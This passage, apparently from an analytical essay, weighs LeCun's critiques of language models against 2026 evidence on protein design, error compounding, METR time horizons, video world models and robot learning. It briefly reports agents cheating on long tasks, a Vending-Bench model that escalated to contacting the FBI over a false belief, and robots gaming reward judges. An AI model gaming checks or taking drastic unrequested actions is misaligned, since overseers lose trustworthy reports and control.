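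1. GPT-6.2 studied the three-dimensional structure of a target and designed a shape to fit it, using reasoning and ordinary computer code. For one target, it first worked out how the two proteins might interact and then wrote a program to explore suitable shapes.
2. Specialised biology models supplied amino-acid sequences (the chemical recipes for the proteins) and chose the most promising candidates.
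3. The company Onava made 322 of the proteins and tested whether they attached to their targets.

Of these, 35 did, or 10.9%. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) gives the number for each target:

| Target | Designs that attached |
|---|---|
| IL-17A | 18 |
| VEGF-A | 8 |
| PD-L1 | 5 |
| IL-7Rα | 3 |
| TrkA | 1 |

More than half of the successes came from a single target, so the model's ability seems uneven. The original RFdiffusion paper reported a 19% success rate, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). The two figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is only rough, but it doesn't suggest that GPT-6.2 is better than a specialised tool.

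In a second, easier experiment, the model rewrote parts of the sequences of proteins that already worked. Of 182 redesigned nanobodies (small antibodies), 128 attached to the target, and 179 of 272 redesigned fragments of medical antibodies still attached to their targets.

The models did better in computer tests than in the laboratory. In one test, which involves designing a protein around a fixed piece of structure, OpenAI's best internal model succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, but GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion. OpenAI warned that the models may have memorized some of the answers to these benchmarks from their training data. The models were poor at predicting a whole protein's structure from its sequence.

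These results are evidence of transfer. A model trained mainly for general use designed physical objects that worked, in a field where it couldn't check its answers exactly. But the specialised models did part of the design and all of the filtering, so OpenAI hasn't shown that GPT-6.2 could do the whole job.

The experiment also shows the value of an exact check. All 322 proteins had passed the computer's filter, but 287 failed in the laboratory. A mathematical proof is finished once it passes Lean, but Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, points out that even a protein that attaches to its target is far from being a drug. Researchers still have to find out whether it attaches to anything else, stays intact, has the desired effect and is safe. A model gets far fewer practice attempts with each of these checks than with Lean.

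### Work that is hard to check

For most office work there is no laboratory test either. Marcus quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn, who says solving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract or work out a company's taxes. That may be right, but the proof isn't evidence for or against it. Testing the claim requires measuring whether practice on checkable problems makes models better at uncheckable ones.

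The public evidence is limited and mixed. Amodei reports substantial transfer, but outsiders can verify little of his report. The review *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* points to much smaller gains outside checkable tasks.

A direct test would be simple, although only a few companies could run it at full scale. They would make two versions of one pretrained model, the first with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code and the second without. Both would draft contracts, plan lessons and diagnose failing businesses, and experts would judge the work without knowing which version had produced it. If the first version's lead grew as its training in mathematics and code increased, Amodei's view would look much stronger.

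Developers can also try to make more work checkable, as has happened in mathematics. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a set of unsolved problems with automatic checks, at first favoured combinatorics and number theory because its creators found the most suitable problems there. Lean has since extended exact checking to almost any theorem that someone can state formally. Tax calculations and circuit designs could plausibly become checkable too, since they have to obey explicit rules. It is much harder to imagine a formal test for whether a novel is good or a negotiation went as well as it could have.

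### Which claims survive

AI's results in mathematics now show that language models can do more than repeat or slightly rework what they have read, and that a system trained to predict tokens can carry out long, exact reasoning. Even before the October release, Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős's problems, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that AI models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done".

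Sutton's argument that generative AI can't make real discoveries also conflicts with the many correct results AI has produced without a complete Lean proof.

LeCun's exception for mathematics keeps his central claim consistent with the most impressive evidence of 2026, but it also narrows the claim. He can no longer cite weak reasoning in general as a sign that the architecture is wrong, and has to show that it fails at something else, such as predicting what happens when a robot picks up a cup.

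Models have become very good at tasks where a computer can check their work, but nobody has yet shown that they can improve as quickly at other tasks. This is still the weakest point in the case for current methods.

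## Do errors build up over long tasks?

The Riemann proof has 17 million lines, and an error in any one of them would have invalidated it. LeCun's best-known argument against language models implies that a system writing one token at a time should fail long before reaching that length.

### LeCun's formula

LeCun made the argument in social media posts, which the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces. Let e be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers for good. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

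P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.001, a 1,000-token answer is right about 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer is right less than 0.01% of the time. LeCun wrote that training can reduce e but can't eliminate the problem, and that the solution is a fluent language model that isn't autoregressive. According to PPC Land, he called autoregressive models "doomed" in a talk at New York University.

The algebra is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a token's chance of being wrong doesn't depend on the tokens before it. It also assumes that an answer never recovers once it has gone wrong. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun acknowledged that independence is a strong assumption (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025, *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*). Fridman asked whether a model might correct itself instead.

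### When a model repairs its mistakes

A model that writes 17 × 24 = 418 can check the product and change it to 408, so a wrong token need not make the final answer wrong. If a model gets 0.1% of its tokens wrong but catches and repairs 99% of those errors, only 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 of its tokens leave an error in the answer. An answer of 10,000 tokens is then right about 90% of the time.

LeCun could reply that this only postpones the failure, because at a million tokens the chance is below 0.01% again. That is true if the model can never correct an error it misses at first. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes testing a different formula, in which the text can leave the right track and return later. If each token has a 0.1% chance of taking the text off track, and each later token has a 1% chance of bringing it back, a long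 text is on track 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001) = 91% of the time, however long it gets. Miranda argues that if this formula fits real systems better, researchers should compare language models with and without a checker before they abandon autoregressive models.

Most tokens may also matter very little. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that whether a long answer is correct depends on a small number of key tokens. Choosing the wrong equation can ruin a solution, but writing "so" instead of "therefore" can't. If only 500 of 10,000 tokens can do lasting damage, the chance of a correct answer at e = 0.001 is 61%.

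However, one error can also make later errors more likely. A pretrained model has learned to continue text written by people, so its own mistakes put it in an unfamiliar situation. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) found that errors in the probabilities GPT-2 gave to sentences grew faster with length than they would have if its errors on single tokens had simply added up. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes a milder version of LeCun's argument. It argues that every task has a maximum possible reliability, which is higher for formal proofs than for creative writing, and that generating an answer token by token lowers it further.

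### Following a plan for a thousand steps

A model can fail at a long task because it chose a bad plan or because it carried out a good one badly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues separated these causes by giving models the plan. Each model received a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, it was given words from the list and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total.

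Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, even when smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn. LeCun's own formula shows why a small improvement in accuracy per step can matter so much. A model that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and at 99.9% it has the same chance of completing 693.

Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, and the models then made more mistakes of their own. Larger models had the same problem, but training models to reason before answering largely fixed it. GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in one turn.

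If earlier mistakes make new ones more likely, deleting them may work better than correcting them later in the text. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) describes a method in which the model estimates its uncertainty at checkpoints, then erases and rewrites doubtful passages before later reasoning depends on them.

Voting can prevent errors too. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues had a small language model solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They gave it the strategy and asked for one move at a time, sampling answers until one was three votes ahead.

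Suppose each sample is wrong 0.1% of the time. Without voting, the chance of a perfect run would be about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶. With voting, the chance of accepting a wrong move would be at most about (0.001/0.999)³, or one in a billion, so the whole run would succeed about 99.9% of the time. This calculation also assumes that errors are independent, because voting doesn't help if every sample contains the same misunderstanding. Few real tasks divide so neatly into small steps, but the experiment shows that an autoregressive model can complete a very long sequence without an error.

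### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests models on tasks that require both planning and execution. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results, which has the form

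p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 0.8. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the 80% horizon is 3 hours. Both horizons measure task difficulty in human time, and an agent usually finishes a task several times faster than a person.

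| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The figures for the two Claude models come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. The figure for Astra is second-hand, from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which also reports that horizons now double every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025, they took slightly more than six months to double.

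In LeCun's formula, doubling the length a model can handle requires halving e. He always accepted that training could reduce e, so this growth doesn't contradict the formula. But the formula gives no reason to expect progress to stop at any particular length.

### Random slips or hard tasks

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that METR's early results roughly fit a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens.

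More detailed results suggest instead that failure depends much more on the task than on luck. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on all six attempts at about a third of the tasks, failed on all six at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips gave it an even chance of success on every task, all six attempts would have the same result only 3% of the time. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* also noted that some models did better on tasks of 8 to 16 hours than on tasks of two to four, which is hard to explain if length itself is the problem.

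In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that it sometimes misread subtle instructions. It also chose poor measures of success on a more open-ended research task. A bad choice at the start can spoil everything that follows, so LeCun is right that early errors spread. But reducing random slips wouldn't fix a model that has misunderstood its goal. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

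### Why long horizons are uncertain

METR warned in May that its tests couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR (2026) expanded the tests to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 took eight hours or more, and only five of those had times measured from people doing them. Staff estimated the times for the rest. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon therefore has a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

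Agents also cheat. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes as illegitimate, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

Another problem is that difficulty for a model doesn't rise evenly with the time a task takes a person. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

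The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) use the rest of the title to describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

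### Long work with and without checks

A proof checker rejects false steps, so later steps can't build on them. An agent can retry each step until the checker accepts it, so the work grows in proportion to the proof's length instead of exponentially. A dead end wastes time without introducing errors into the rest of the proof. This helps explain how the Riemann proof could reach 17 million lines.

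*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) shows how one false belief can lead to more errors over a long task. In this simulation, a model runs a vending-machine business for months, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee of $2. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly believed that a delivery had arrived, and nothing forced it to check before acting. When it couldn't restock the machine, it decided that the business had failed and tried to close the business. The simulation kept charging the fee, so the model tried to report the charges to the FBI. Every model in the study had runs that went wrong, and they rarely recovered, though today's models are much stronger.

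Much ordinary work has no exact checker either, and models do less well at it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

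*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's November study, the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. But figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) put the agents' 80% horizon, the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time, at only about 12 minutes on OpenAI's internal work. If the risk of failure per hour were constant, 46% success on three-hour tasks would imply an 80% horizon of about 50 minutes. The agents therefore fail at short tasks more often than LeCun's formula would suggest from their results on long ones.

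Some of those short tasks may be unclear or impossible. If 15% of them were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Even so, the gap between METR's tests and office work is large enough to matter.

### Scoring a whole answer at once

An energy-based model scores a complete answer and can change any part of it, so it can correct an early mistake directly. A language model can also correct an early mistake, but it has to write more tokens to do so.

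However, using an energy function moves the risk of error from writing the answer to judging it. The function has to score complete answers correctly, and the number of wrong ones grows exponentially with length. With 20 parts and ten options for each, there are 10²⁰ possible answers. If the function wrongly gives one in 10¹⁵ of them a lower energy than the correct answer, a search for low energy will favor about 100,000 wrong answers over the correct one. In a puzzle such as Sudoku, exact rules can supply an energy function without such errors, but a language model can use the same rules to check its work.

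LeCun's planner can also accumulate errors, because it predicts each future state from the one it has just predicted. If every prediction puts a robot's hand one millimetre too far to the left, a plan with 50 predictions misses by five centimetres. LeCun proposes carrying out only the first few actions, looking at the result and planning again. Like checking each step of a proof, this catches errors before they build up, but a robot can't undo some mistakes, such as dropping a glass.

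## Learning how the physical world behaves

A robot can plan to carry a glass across a room only if it can predict roughly what the glass will do. LeCun doubts that text can teach a machine to make such predictions. As support, he compares the amount of text a language model is trained on with the amount of visual data that reaches a small child's brain.

### A child's eyes and a model's text

In LeCun's calculation, a large language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens of 3 bytes each, or 9 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second:

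16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

Both totals are close to 10¹⁴. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 500,000 years to read the model's text, but the child takes in a similar amount of data in four years. LeCun concludes that text alone holds too little information for human-level intelligence.

The arithmetic is correct, and 16,000 hours is reasonable at 11 waking hours a day. The rate for the optic nerves is much less certain. LeCun once used a rate ten times as high, which made the child's total ten times larger.

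A bigger problem is that bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Uncompressed high-definition video takes about 187 million bytes a second, but a streaming service can send it using about one million, because most of each frame repeats the one before. By LeCun's count, even a child who stares at a wall for an hour takes in 7 billion bytes. Text is much denser, since a sentence such as "water expands when it freezes" sums up many observations.

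LeCun replies that redundancy is useful because a network that learns by prediction needs patterns to find. That is true, since it would learn nothing from random bytes. But it also means that the number of bytes can't settle the argument either way.

People who are blind from birth become just as intelligent as anyone else, so the 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data aren't necessary for intelligence. Blind people still learn from touch, hearing and their own movements, so their example doesn't show that text alone is enough.

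The comparison also leaves out the images and video on which the leading models now train.

### An object on a moving table

In January 2022 LeCun gave the podcaster Lex Fridman an example of knowledge that he thought no text contained: if someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object moves with it. He said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this from text. The following year GPT-4, which had learned mostly from text, could say what happens to the object.

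LeCun's prediction was wrong because a model can infer facts that its training text doesn't state. A network that has learned that things move with whatever they stand on can better predict physics exercises, advice on moving furniture and stories about drinks on trains. Later models may also have been trained on discussions of LeCun's example, but they answer variations on it correctly.

Describing what usually happens is still easier than predicting what one particular cup will do. The cup stays in place on the table only if the table's acceleration is below μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between them and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. If μ is 0.3, the limit is about 2.9 metres per second squared. Any leading language model can write out this formula, but a robot has to judge from a camera image, quickly enough to react, how slippery the cup is and whether it will tip over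 before it slides.

### What V-JEPA 2 learned by watching

LeCun's group at Meta tried to teach a network this kind of judgement from video. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025) describes a billion-parameter encoder trained on more than a million hours of video, mostly from the internet. The researchers hid parts of each clip and had the network predict the representation of the missing parts.

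V-JEPA 2 was trained on a million hours of video, about 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. If it understands the world less well than a child, a shortage of video can't be the whole reason. Increasing the training set from 2 million clips to 22 million raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by only one point, while a larger network added 1.5 points. The team also selected much of the video for its similarity to the training sets of standard tests.

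A classifier trained on the frozen encoder's output recognised 77.3% of the actions in Something-Something v2, a collection of short clips in which the movement matters more than the objects. The image encoder DINOv2 scored only 50.7% on the same test because it had learned from still pictures.

A harder test, Epic-Kitchens-100, uses video from cameras that people wore while cooking. The model sees a clip that stops one second before an action begins and makes five guesses at the action. V-JEPA 2's guesses included the right answer 39.7% of the time, averaged over the kinds of action. The best earlier system, which used a language model and had 8 billion parameters, scored 27.6%. Many of V-JEPA 2's mistakes were plausible, such as predicting that the cook would put down a package of spices when it was a package of tea. Accuracy fell when the model had to predict more than a second ahead.

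### From watching to acting

Video of people doesn't show what a robot's commands will do. The team therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, including failed attempts. For each quarter of a second, the predictor received the current image's representation and the change in the gripper's position, angle and opening, and had to predict the next image's representation.

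The robot plans from a picture of the goal, much as LeWorldModel does. The team tried this on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a 2024 robot model that imitates recorded actions. Each figure below comes from 20 trials:

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
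| Carry a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Carry a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

These are impressive results for 62 hours of robot data in unfamiliar rooms, but 20 trials give only a rough estimate. Strangely, the robot did better at picking up a box and placing it than at grasping one. For the longer task, people gave it two extra pictures, one of the gripper holding the object and one of the object near its destination. People had therefore already divided the task into steps, the part of planning that LeCun's 2022 design left unsolved.

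The same paper has the most direct test of LeCun's claim that generating images is wasteful. The researchers adapted Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, to the same robot data and used it for planning. Cosmos needed four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2 needed 16 seconds and evaluated ten times as many possibilities, so each prediction took about 150 times as long with Cosmos. Cosmos never completed the pick-and-place task, whereas V-JEPA 2 succeeded in 80% of trials with the cup and 50% with the box.

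This supports LeCun's view, but the models differed in several ways. Cosmos had 7 billion parameters, more than 20 times as many as V-JEPA 2's predictor, and it wasn't designed to control robots. A smaller generator designed for planning might have done much better.

Assran and colleagues report several limits of the robot system. The model has to infer from the picture which way the arm will move, so they moved the camera by hand until they found a position that worked. Its predictions get worse the further ahead they go, and in the comparison with Cosmos both planners looked only one action ahead. The robot also needs a picture of the goal and can't work from a verbal instruction such as "tidy up".

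### Better grasping, and an awkward result

The latest version, *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026), learns from the visible parts of a clip as well as the hidden ones, which encourages it to record where things are. It also applies the training objective at several layers of the encoder. Success at grasping with a real robot rose by 20 points, while recognition rose only from 77.3% to 77.7% and anticipation from 39.7% to 40.8%. A model can evidently become much more useful to a robot without improving much on these older tests.

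A result from Apple is harder to reconcile with LeCun's dislike of predicting pixels. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to fill in missing pixels, froze it, and then trained a second network to predict its representations. Because the first network was frozen, the second couldn't make its task easier by making all the targets alike. With the second network as the encoder for a robot's world model, the success rate was 89%, compared with 66% for V-JEPA 2 at the same size.

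The final system still predicts representations, as LeCun recommends, but it learned them from a network that had predicted pixels. LeWorldModel, however, got worse when its training also required it to reconstruct the image. Perhaps predicting pixels helps a network learn what a scene contains but hinders a small network that has to plan. LeCun's 2022 argument, which starts from the premise that detail is unpredictable, doesn't explain why predicting pixels should help at all.

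### Three routes from prediction to action

The main rivals of JEPA differ in what they predict and in how the prediction leads to an action:

| Approach | What the network predicts | How this leads to an action |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA world model | A representation of the next state | A planner searches for actions whose predicted result is close to the goal |
| Generative world model | The next video frames, or a three-dimensional scene | Another system practises inside the generated world, or a planner searches through it |
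| Robot policy | The robot's next movements | The robot carries them out |

Generative world models get far more research attention than JEPAs. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) classifies 163 papers that present working systems. Of these, 100 generate video or similar data piece by piece or by diffusion (gradually removing noise from an image), and only five use a JEPA. The survey focuses on generative models, so the real gap is probably smaller.

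Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from August 2025, turns a written description into a virtual world a person can explore, producing 24 frames a second in response to their movements. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, adapted it in February 2026 to simulate situations its cars almost never encounter, such as a tornado. The adapted version generates camera images and matching readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

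AI systems can also practise inside a generated world. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 to predict what happens in the video game Minecraft from recordings of people playing, then used reinforcement learning inside the model's own predictions. Obtaining diamonds in Minecraft can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 was the first system to do it without practising in the game itself. It succeeded in under 1% of its attempts, but the result shows that a generative model can be accurate enough for a system to learn a long task inside it.

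World Labs, a company co-founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, built one of the most advanced generative models of 2026. Its *Atlas* (2026) describes a single network that takes in text, images, video and three-dimensional scenes. The network can produce up to a minute of high-resolution video while the viewer precisely controls the camera, and the company says it outperforms specialised systems at reconstructing real places from photographs. Engineers can use such reconstructions to train robots. However, these achievements concern images and geometry, and provide little evidence about whether a robot can handle physical objects, such as by picking up a cup.

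World Labs finds that Atlas improves with more computing power and expects this to continue. Language-model companies have made the same bet about their own models. World Labs (2026) announced that it agreed in September to join the chip maker AMD, partly to get closer to the hardware.

### Why a convincing video is not a simulator

An ordinary simulator stores the position, weight and speed of every object. A generative model produces a likely continuation of what it has seen without explicitly storing these properties, so objects can appear or vanish without a cause, and the same action can have different effects at different times.

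Wang and colleagues consider another weakness more neglected. Only six of the 163 systems let a program check the state of the world while it is running, such as whether a drawer is closed or how heavy a box is. Reinforcement learning needs this information. In an ordinary simulator, a line of code can check that the cup is on the shelf and give a reward. In a generated video, a second model has to judge this from the picture, and the robot may learn to get a reward by misleading that model instead of moving the cup.

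### Robots built on language models

Robot policies extend the current approach most directly. Engineers start with a model that has already been trained on text and images, then fine-tune it on recordings of people operating robots. Given a camera image and an instruction such as "put the sponge in the sink", the model outputs movements. It has already learned what a sponge is from its earlier training, so it only has to learn how to move from the recordings. In LeCun's terms, this is the fast mode without the slow one, because the model reacts without predicting what will happen.

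LeCun's main objection is that imitation takes a huge number of examples. Reinforcement learning can reduce this problem. In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence reported on a policy that learned from its own practice and from human corrections. Robots using the policy folded laundry in real homes, assembled boxes and made espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, the practice more than doubled how much work the robot got done and roughly halved its failures. The sequence of pretraining, imitation and reinforcement learning that works for text seems to work for robots too, though much more slowly, because each attempt at a physical task takes time.

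A small comparison suggests that neither planning nor imitation is better in general. The paper *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) tested three JEPA-style world models and a simple imitation policy, not based on a language model, on the same simulated tasks. LeWorldModel succeeded 94% of the time at pushing a T-shaped block into position, compared with 75% for the imitation policy. At moving a cube, LeWorldModel succeeded 72% of the time and the imitation policy 84%. Another world model, DINO-WM, scored 92% and 86% on the same two tasks.

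The approaches are also becoming harder to tell apart. Nvidia's Cosmos 3, from June 2026, combines an autoregressive transformer for reasoning with a diffusion model for generating images, sound and actions. If a system like this could control a capable household robot, LeCun could attribute the success to its world model, while his opponents could attribute it to token prediction.

### Testing what models understand

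Developmental psychologists test babies by showing them something impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. Babies who expect the ball to reappear look longer. Researchers can test a predictive network the same way by measuring its prediction error, which should be larger for an impossible video than for an ordinary one.

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido and colleagues at Meta, 2025) used this method to compare different kinds of models on the same videos. V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, identified the impossible video 98% of the time on the IntPhys test. Networks that predict pixels and multimodal language models, which handle images as well as text, scored closer to chance. Even a V-JEPA model trained on just one week of video did better than chance.

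This is probably the best evidence that predicting representations teaches some physics more easily than predicting pixels does. But the comparison with language models is not entirely fair, because they had to answer a question in words, while the other networks only had to make a larger prediction error on physically impossible videos. The language models also dated from 2024, and IntPhys uses simple computer-generated scenes.

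On harder tests, JEPA's advantage mostly disappears. Meta's *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025) presented three new tests, including IntPhys 2, which uses more complex scenes. People get nearly all of IntPhys 2 right, but V-JEPA 2 does little better than chance in many conditions.

Another test consists of pairs of almost identical videos with the same question but opposite answers. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. People score about 93%. The V-JEPA 2 encoder can't answer questions by itself, so the team attached it to a language model with 8 billion parameters. The combination scored 44.5%, the best result for a model of its size.

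Multimodal language models had similar trouble at the time. *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (2025) found that they were significantly worse than people at predicting how a scene will change. Video generators also did poorly on Physics-IQ, a 2025 test that compares generated videos with films of real experiments. How realistic a model's videos looked was unrelated to how well they obeyed physics.

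Nobody appears to have repeated these comparisons with the leading models of late 2026, which are far stronger at most other tasks, so the old scores are poor evidence of what current methods can't do. A good comparison would show the same videos to a JEPA, a video generator, a multimodal language model and people, and let each model respond in the way that suits it.

Even that would leave out action. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks, places only four in its category for tests that connect prediction to action. One checks whether a robot could carry out what a model has predicted.

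### What happens when the background changes

The most damaging evidence about today's JEPA-style world models comes from LeCun's own collaborators. Maes and colleagues changed one feature at a time in the simulated block-pushing task and measured how often three models still succeeded:

| What changed | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Background colour | 6% | 6% | 10% |
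| Agent's colour | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Agent's size | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Agent's shape | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Block's shape | 12% | 14% | 8% |

The results in the first row are far below LeWorldModel's 94% in the ordinary test, so this version of the test was evidently harder even before anything changed. Changing the background colour doesn't affect the physics, yet it cut LeWorldModel's success rate by almost nine-tenths.

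This result occurs because a JEPA learns to leave out detail it can't predict, which isn't always the irrelevant detail it is supposed to ignore. If the background has the same colour in every training video, it is perfectly predictable, so nothing in the training teaches the network to ignore that colour or to handle a new one sensibly. DINO-WM, whose encoder had already been trained on millions of varied photographs, lost relatively little when the agent's colour changed, although it started from a much lower score.

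This experiment shows that predicting representations isn't enough to make a model robust. It doesn't show that large JEPAs would be equally fragile, because its networks were tiny. V-JEPA 2 worked in two laboratories that weren't in its training data. The obvious remedy for fragility is more varied training data, which Amodei also credits for language models beginning to generalise.

A second finding, that the prediction errors behind successful and failed plans largely overlapped, may cause more trouble for anyone who wants to scale these models up. Developers of language models can be fairly confident that a model is improving when its loss falls, but a world model's prediction error may fall without the robot getting any better at its task.

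LeCun's group is also trying to build models that can adjust after training. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a method by Ying Wang, LeCun and two colleagues that lets a world model respond to mismatches while planning, such as an object weighing less than expected. If this works outside simulations, it would address both brittleness and a small part of continual learning.

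### Cats, ten-year-olds and cars

LeCun often says that no machine understands the physical world as well as a house cat, and that no robot can clear a dinner table and load the dishwasher as a ten-year-old can the first time someone asks. According to Dina, he was still comparing ChatGPT unfavourably with a toddler in July 2026. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that he cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and movement are easy for people but hard for machines, and says language models "are limited to the discrete world of text."

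The claim about cats is hard to test because nobody has specified which of a cat's abilities a machine would have to match. The claim about ten-year-olds is more useful because anyone can test it by watching a robot try to load a dishwasher.

On the published evidence, LeCun is still right about the dishwasher. If a robot loaded 30 items with the 80% success rate V-JEPA 2 achieved when placing a cup, it would finish without a mistake about once in 800 attempts. At five minutes an item, the job would take two and a half hours, and someone would have to supply three pictures for every plate. The best robot policies are much faster and more reliable on tasks they were trained on, but a child can do the job in a strange kitchen with unfamiliar dishes and knows without being told that a wooden bowl may not belong in the machine. A language model can supply that knowledge, so what robots lack is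 mostly reliable movement and the ability to recover from a slip.

Waymo has carried members of the public without a driver since 2020, though self-driving cars may compare badly with LeCun's teenage learner. In a 2025 study of 56.7 million driverless miles, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than expected from human drivers in the same places. The study was not independent, and Waymo's cars drive only in areas the company has prepared for. Even so, a machine has become better than most people at a difficult physical task without the complete architecture that LeCun proposed.

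The teenager still learns far faster and can drive in a town that nobody has mapped. For driving, slow learning may not matter much, because a company can copy one trained driver into every car it builds. Slow learning is a bigger problem for housework, because every kitchen is different and a robot has to learn each one from very little experience.

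## Energy-based models compared with language models

The best evidence for LeCun's ideas comes from video and robotics. Language and reasoning are a harder test, because the current approach is strongest there. An energy-based model that clearly beat language models at these tasks with the same amount of computation would be strong evidence for a new paradigm.

### Two ways to write the same model

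Language models are energy-based in a broad sense, since the score they give each possible next token is an energy with the sign reversed. LeCun wants a single energy for the whole answer. Miranda (2026), in *Why Energy-Based Models?*, compares how the two kinds of model handle the partition function Z, the sum used to turn scores into probabilities. A language model computes a small sum over possible tokens at each step, while a model of whole answers would have to sum over all possible answers at once.

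Language models generate text one token at a time. *Residual Energy Based Models for Text Generation*, a paper by Facebook researchers, attributes incoherence in long passages to this method. But Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) prove in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* that a good enough language model already takes possible later tokens into account when choosing each one.

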